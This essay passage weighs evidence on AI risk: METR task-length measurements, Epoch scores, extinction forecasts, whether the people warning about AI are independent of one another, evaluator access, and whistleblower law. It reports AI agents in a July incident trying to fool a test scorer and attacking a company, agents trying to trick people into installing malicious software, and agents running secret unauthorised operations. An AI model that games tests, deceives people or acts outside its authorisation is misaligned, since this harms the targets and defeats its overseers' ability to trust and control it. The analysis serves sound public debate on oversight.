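METR also measures how long a task AI can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives this length as 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. That is a 61-fold increase in 29 months, doubling about every five months. By spring 2026 the figure for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos was at least 16 hours. SuanNi, in *Can AI Go Rogue?*, cites METR's work in reporting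 that the strongest agents can handle tasks of more than two full working days.

METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks that long. In March 2026 it also corrected a modelling assumption, which lowered recent figures by up to 20%. Succeeding half the time is also not good enough for most jobs. During the Hugging Face investigation, METR found that a GPT-5.6 Sol agent had left a large amount of data out of a chart, and thought a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most such errors.

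Epoch AI, a research group, combines the results of many tests into a single score. GPT-4 scored about 126, GPT-5 150, and GPT-6 Astra 167 in September 2026. The best score rose by about 10 points a year from GPT-4 to GPT-5 and 16 points a year from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. Epoch finds that growth sped up around April 2024 and has been fairly steady since.

A point on this scale has no everyday meaning, and companies can train their models to do well on tests. Epoch isn't wholly independent of the industry, since OpenAI funded the creation of one of its mathematics tests. Still, the two groups measure different things in different ways and both find rapid growth, which a reader can accept without trusting anyone who has resigned from an AI company.

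Neither measure shows that the growth will continue. If the growth continued at a doubling every four months, 16 hours would become 128 in a year, or about three working weeks.

### Whether extinction could follow

No one can check this claim against records, and estimates vary widely. The Irish Times compares two from 2023. Nine expert forecasters put the chance that an AI catastrophe would kill most of humanity by 2200 at 30.5%. In a larger study that included 89 "superforecasters", people with unusually good prediction records, the estimated chance of extinction through AI by 2100 was 0.38%.

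The two groups were asked about different periods, and only one was asked about AI killing everyone rather than most people. If the nine forecasters' risk were the same every year, it would come to about 15% by 2100. But most of the gap between the two groups' estimates remains. Geoffrey Hinton's estimate, which Common Dreams gives as 10–20%, is close to the higher figure.

The philosopher Carissa Véliz thinks the superforecasters are probably nearer the truth. But she mainly concludes that "predictions are all over the place because we are clueless", so we can learn little about the world from them. She is right that a listener shouldn't treat any of these numbers as a measurement, because the superforecasters built their records on questions settled within months or a few years, and nobody has a record of predicting extinctions.

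Michael Vermeer, the RAND researcher who calls such forecasts "prophecies", has also studied with colleagues how nuclear weapons, pathogens and deliberate changes to the climate might cause human extinction. According to the Los Angeles Times, all three would require human action. This is a real obstacle, but an AI system might get people to act for it. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026) notes that AI agents have already tried to trick people into installing malicious software.

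A defender of the estimates can reply that governments have to decide anyway. A government that refuses to estimate the danger and leaves AI companies alone is acting as if the danger were below its threshold for action. All the estimates may also support the same decision. If a safeguard would remove the danger and costs a thousandth of what extinction would destroy, it is worth having whether the risk is 0.38% or 15%. If it costs a twentieth, the answer depends on which forecasters are right, and Véliz's doubts become a serious problem.

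The estimates are also hard to combine, because the result depends on the method. The simple average of 0.38% and 15% is about 8%, while averaging the odds geometrically, which many forecasters prefer, gives about 2.5%. The evidence about AI does not show which method is better.

Véliz also argues that frightening forecasts can increase risk, because frightened people may hand power to those who promise safety. This argument, like Marcus's point about investors, affects whether to publicise a forecast but not how accurate it is.

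### What the checkable claims say about extinction

We would expect to see fear among staff, disobedient agents and fast-growing abilities if AI were going to kill everyone, but we might well see them even if it were not. Suppose the chance of seeing all three is 95% in the first case and 50% in the second. The likelihood ratio is then 1.9, so seeing all three should raise a listener's estimate of the chance of extinction from 5% to about 9%. The 50% is a guess, and someone who thinks disobedient agents would be very rare in a safe world should raise the estimate by more.

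The agents in the July incident were trying to get a better test score. According to METR, they had found no general way to fool the scorer by 13 July, when Hugging Face cancelled their access. Anyone who argues from this incident to extinction still has to explain why a future system would pursue something that kills people, and why nobody could shut it out. SuanNi's summary of METR's wider risk report says that agents could start small unauthorised operations in secret, but that these failed under thorough investigation. More capable systems might do better, so growing abilities matter to the argument, but they aren't enough to establish either point.

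Doubts about extinction don't weaken the other claims. A reader who puts the chance of extinction at one in a million still has good reason to believe that about 700 agents attacked a company, because the evidence is in the company's records. Some people who dismiss the extinction claim worry about AI for other reasons. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, told TVW that the biggest danger is centralised control of the AI through which people will get their information. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein denies that superintelligence is coming and fears the people who control the technology.

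### How independent the warners are of one another

Half of the signatures that Trask counted came from Anthropic. Coxon and Hubinger worked there, and so did Joe Benton before he joined METR. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR employees who investigated the July attack, used to work for Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz, who also paid for Coxon's scholarship. Many people in this group read the same online forums and learned the arguments that AI could cause human extinction from the same few writers, including Bostrom and Yudkowsky.

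How much this matters depends on the claim. People who worked at Anthropic are the right witnesses to what its staff believe. The evidence of disobedient agents comes from Hugging Face, OpenAI and a British government institute, and it involves models from two rival companies. Cotra's career can't explain why OpenAI's server name appears in Hugging Face's records. But when ten people give a high estimate of the risk of extinction after reading the same book, they are all relying on one argument, so the later estimates add little to the first.

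One warning can also prompt another. In November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving" and that people could lose control of it. According to Common Dreams, he was implicitly reacting to an Anthropic mathematician's claim to have found, with Claude's help, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem. Nobody had yet verified the proof. An error in it would also weaken Wang's warning somewhat, although he works for a competitor and had his own view of how fast models were improving.

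People who work in the same surroundings don't always agree. LeCun and Wang both held senior posts at Meta but disagree about the danger. Hinton came to his view after decades of academic work on neural networks, a different route from Coxon's. A listener can judge how much a new warning adds by asking what this person has seen that the earlier warners had not.

### Outside evaluators inside the companies

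METR could investigate the July attack only because OpenAI invited it in. The Decoder lists the access that METR says a thorough investigation needs, which is a good deal more than it had:

| What investigators need | What METR had |
|---|---|
| **To run every model involved** | GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had locked away the model behind about 95% of the agents. |
| **Complete transcripts** | About 1,300, covering a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board |
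| **Interviews with staff** | Conversations with nine researchers |
| **To search the training data** | Nothing, because training was outside the agreed scope |
| **To retrain models without parts of the data** | Nothing, for the same reason |

In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to having outside evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. These promises are voluntary, and their value depends on terms that a company can change. If evaluators could publish without the company's approval, and the company couldn't remove them after a bad report, the public would have something close to the independent inspection that the town council needs for its dam.

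### Incident reports and legal protection

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law defines these incidents narrowly. They include a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to get round controls only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Nobody was hurt in July, so lawyers could dispute whether OpenAI had to report the attack.

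SB 53 also forbids developers from punishing employees for reporting a catastrophic danger to the authorities or their managers, but only if those employees' job is to assess or manage critical safety risks. It probably would not protect a researcher like Coxon, who trained models and spoke to the public.

*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains that ordinary whistleblower law protects people who report violations of the law, but many of the feared dangers of AI aren't illegal. The paper also describes how Daniel Kokotajlo, when he left OpenAI in 2024, risked shares worth nearly $2 million by refusing to promise never to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

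The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would go further by protecting current and former employees and contractors who report security weaknesses, breaches of federal law, or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger (The Legal 500, *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders*, 2026). Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 and tried to speed it through the Senate in late September 2026, but it was still pending in early November. If it doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections and seem eager to investigate AI companies. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring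 expects bills on the safety of advanced models but warns that divided government makes their timing uncertain.

The European Commission's AI Office opened an online channel in November 2025 for anonymous reports of breaches of the EU's AI Act. Since August 2026, EU law has also protected workers who make such reports from retaliation. An employee in San Francisco can use the channel, but European employment law would help little if an American employer fired them.

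Better protection for warners would make each warning weaker evidence of sincerity, because the warner would be giving up less than Kokotajlo was prepared to. It would also bring in reports from people who now keep quiet. If they can take documents to an official who can inspect a company's records, the official will depend less on judging their sincerity.
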